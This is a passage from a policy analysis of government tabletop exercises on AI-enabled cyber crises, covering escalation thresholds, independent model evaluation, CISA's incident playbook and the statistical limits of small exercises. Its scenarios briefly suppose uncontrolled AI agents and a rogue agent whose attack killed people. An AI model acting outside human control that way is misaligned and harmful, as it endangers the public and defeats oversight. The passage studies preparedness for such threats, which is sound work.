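All three groups had trouble deciding whether they were in a crisis. Shamir and colleagues report that, without clear triggers, the players spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. This is especially hard with AI-enabled cyberattacks because there may be many of them without any one being spectacular. Officials can judge a flood by its water level, but a hundred break-ins at different organisations may look like unrelated, routine problems for different agencies.

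An *escalation threshold*, a sign agreed in advance for when to pass a problem to a higher level of government, would shorten the debate. Suppose a country normally has four serious attacks a week on essential services, and the number rises to 6, 9, 14 and then 20 over four weeks. The table compares three possible triggers for a meeting of the cabinet's crisis committee. The false-alarm rates assume that attacks in normal times are independent.

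| Trigger | When the committee meets | False alarms in normal times |
|---|---|---|
| At least 8 attacks in one week | Week 2 | 2 or 3 a year |
| At least 8 attacks in two consecutive weeks | Week 3 | About 1 in 7 years |
| At least 12 attacks in one week | Week 3 | About 1 in 20 years |

The third trigger gives fewer false alarms than the second, but it is not always as fast. If attacks doubled to an average of eight a week and stayed there, the third trigger would take about nine weeks on average to go off, and the second about five. Real gangs attack in campaigns, so all three triggers would give more false alarms than the table shows.

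A government can tolerate a few false alarms if the trigger only starts a meeting. It should set a higher threshold for costly actions, such as forcing a company to suspend a model. China's standards committee sorts AI incidents into four levels of severity, which could serve as a starting point. The count of attacks also has to be reliable, but victims do not report every attack.

### Who can assess the model

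The players also lacked a trustworthy way to find out how dangerous FlowGPT was. They depended on risk assessments that the developer provided voluntarily and might have biased in its own favour. The developer was the government's national champion, so ministers had some incentive to believe favourable assessments.

Britain created its AI Security Institute partly to provide independent assessments. Of the three countries in the exercises, only France is itself a member of the international network of such institutes. Germany and the Netherlands are connected to it through the EU's membership.

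Since August 2026, a cabinet has also been able to ask the EU's AI Office to use its enforcement powers, though the Office has few evaluators. The shortest deadline for an incident report under the Code of Practice is two days, so ministers would have to make decisions in the first hours of a crisis without one.

### What the officials asked for

Shamir and colleagues group the players' requests into six priorities:

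- escalation thresholds agreed before a crisis
- a review of how exposed essential services and government systems are, because agencies without one could not tell what to protect first
- technical experts who can evaluate AI risks independently of developers
- specific, practical advice for the organisations most at risk, which players found more useful than broad warnings or silence
- international arrangements that can start quickly, because negotiations during the crisis were too slow
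- a regular flow of information from developers, with public funding and government contracts as leverage

Only the last request depends heavily on a developer wanting something from the state. Independent evaluation might even be easier in the second turn, because government experts could download the open-weight model and test it without permission. A government with a limited budget could therefore start with the thresholds and the review of defences, which would be useful whichever kind of model the criminals had.

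The requests leave unresolved a disagreement over which countries should receive intelligence about the attacks. Some of it would help every country defend itself, but sharing it widely could inform potential adversaries. The players considered sharing it with a small circle of trusted countries and sharing it much more broadly. An exercise can show ministers that they need a position on this, but they have to choose that position themselves.

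### How CISA wrote a playbook

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) held two exercises in 2024 for a narrower purpose, to help it write a procedure for companies and governments to share information about AI incidents.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) held its first AI tabletop exercise in June, a four-hour session at a Microsoft office in Virginia. CyberScoop's *CISA leads first tabletop exercise for AI cybersecurity* reports that 50 AI experts from 15 companies, including OpenAI and Microsoft, took part alongside the FBI, the National Security Agency and other American agencies. Cybersecurity agencies from Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand observed. A CISA official said part of the work was to establish a common vocabulary with AI companies that had not worked with the agency before.

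That vocabulary determines which events a procedure covers. According to SecurityWeek's *CISA Conducts First AI Cyber Incident Response Exercise*, the June exercise dealt with incidents that endanger an AI system, other systems that it enables or creates, or the information stored on them, and that disrupt the system's behaviour enough to require intervention. This definition fits ANSSI's poisoned airport model well but FlowGPT badly, because FlowGPT worked normally while criminals used it to attack other people's computers. If a government has prepared only for attacks on AI systems, its procedure may not apply when attackers use AI against other targets.

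CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* explains that the agency then drafted the playbook and tested the draft in a second exercise with AI companies and critical infrastructure operators that were adopting AI. CISA published the playbook in January 2025. It advises companies on how to share information voluntarily and explains what CISA may do with that information. CISA's announcement credits about 150 specialists who took part in the two exercises and promises regular updates to the playbook.

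The order of events supports CISA's claim that the exercises shaped the playbook. In the June session, participants explored what people needed to share, and in the later one they had a draft to criticise. But the announcement does not identify any passage that changed after the second exercise, so outsiders cannot tell whether participants found serious faults or mostly approved the draft.

ANSSI had a similar aim but produced no official procedure. More than 200 professionals discussed 11 questions during its exercise, and ANSSI presents their recommendations as a summary that does not commit the participants or the organisers. In ANSSI's *Synthèse des échanges des participants autour des questions directrices*, the participants recommend disconnecting a compromised AI system from the internet but leaving its power on, because switching it off could destroy evidence. They also want a crisis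 checklist, written in advance, that assigns responsibilities. ANSSI published its scenario and materials in English so that other organisations can run the exercise.

### How much a small exercise can prove

The three European sessions involved between 45 and 60 people in total. RAND's American runs in 2025 were smaller, and the players' role titles could mislead readers about who the players were. The participant table in Smith and colleagues lists 50 players, of whom only 17 were current or former government officials. The other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere, and one of the four groups had 11 analysts and a single current or former government staff member.

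The designers also choose the threat, which was criminals with a capable model in the European exercises and AI agents that nobody controlled in RAND's American ones. *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a July 2026 exercise in which members of the US House of Representatives responded to simulated Chinese attacks during a crisis over Taiwan. Each choice makes some requests more likely. If a script gives ministers no independent assessment of a model, they will probably ask for one. The AI Security Institute, which provides such assessments, helped design the European exercises. Ministers may still be right to ask, but the exercise is weak evidence that this request matters more than others.

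Players can also steer the result. DGAP (2021), a German foreign policy think tank, designed an exercise to help EU diplomats face a taboo subject, and found that the diplomats had already wanted an excuse to discuss it. It warns that policymakers routinely learn to manipulate exercises in favour of their existing aims. Adding competition between colleagues was supposed to prevent this, but it too reinforced old biases.

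Defenders of exercises can reply that the exercises are meant to find gaps in plans, not to estimate how likely a crisis is. *Train as you fight* (2026), a commentary by Ian West and Keith Gologorsky, argues that agencies need realistic exercises as well as checklists and response plans to expose their blind spots. If two ministers discover during an exercise that each expected the other to call the power companies, they have found a real fault, however unlikely the scenario was, and don't need a control group to confirm it.

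This reply is convincing for faults that an exercise finds, but not for those it misses. If a gap would cause trouble in one session out of four, there is a 42% chance (0.75³) that three independent sessions would all miss it. A plan that passes three exercises may therefore still have serious faults. A table-top exercise also tests decisions rather than equipment. In RAND's American runs, players wanted to shut down vulnerable robots, vehicles and infrastructure but did not know whether the government could do so, which only a practical drill could establish.

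Agreement between groups adds some support to a finding. If three randomly chosen groups all get stuck on the same question, we can be 95% confident that at least 37% of such groups would. The European groups were not a random sample and all faced the same script, but the trouble they shared with the crisis threshold is unlikely to come from one minister's misunderstanding.

The American exercises show that a group's disagreements can also reveal what a plan depends on. In the first turn, a cyberattack of unknown origin had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Players who suspected China wanted to prepare for a military confrontation, but if a rogue AI agent was responsible, the response would have required rapid cooperation with China. The players could not do both, so Smith and colleagues identify a quick way to trace an attack as a priority. The players also found measures that would help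 no matter who was responsible, such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised.

### Repeating an exercise after changing the plan

An exercise can reveal a gap without showing that a proposed remedy would close it. The European players thought escalation thresholds would have helped them respond sooner, which is plausible, but nobody compared a group that had thresholds with one that didn't. A government that wants to test a remedy should change the plan and repeat the exercise.

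CISA's second exercise is the nearest public example. It tested a draft that drew on the first exercise, but CISA does not report giving both groups the same scenario or measuring whether the second did better. Smith and colleagues proposed a closer test, in which players in future runs of their scenario might be able to trace the attack quickly or have a prepared playbook to criticise. In another *Infinite Potential* report, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) instead applied the method to a new scenario involving biological threats. This adds to the list of potentially useful preparations but does not show whether any of them works.

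A basic comparison would need only six groups. The organisers could give three of them the new plan, chosen at random, and record which groups reach a decision within 30 minutes. If all three groups with the plan did so and none of the others did, chance alone would produce that split only once in 20 times:

1 ÷ (number of ways to choose 3 groups from 6) = 1 ÷ 20 = 5%

Most governments could manage six two-hour sessions, but detecting a smaller benefit would require many more groups. Each session would need new players, because a group that already knew about the open-weight rival would do better in the second turn with or without a plan. The organisers should also judge the quality of the decisions, since a threshold could help ministers agree quickly on the wrong response.
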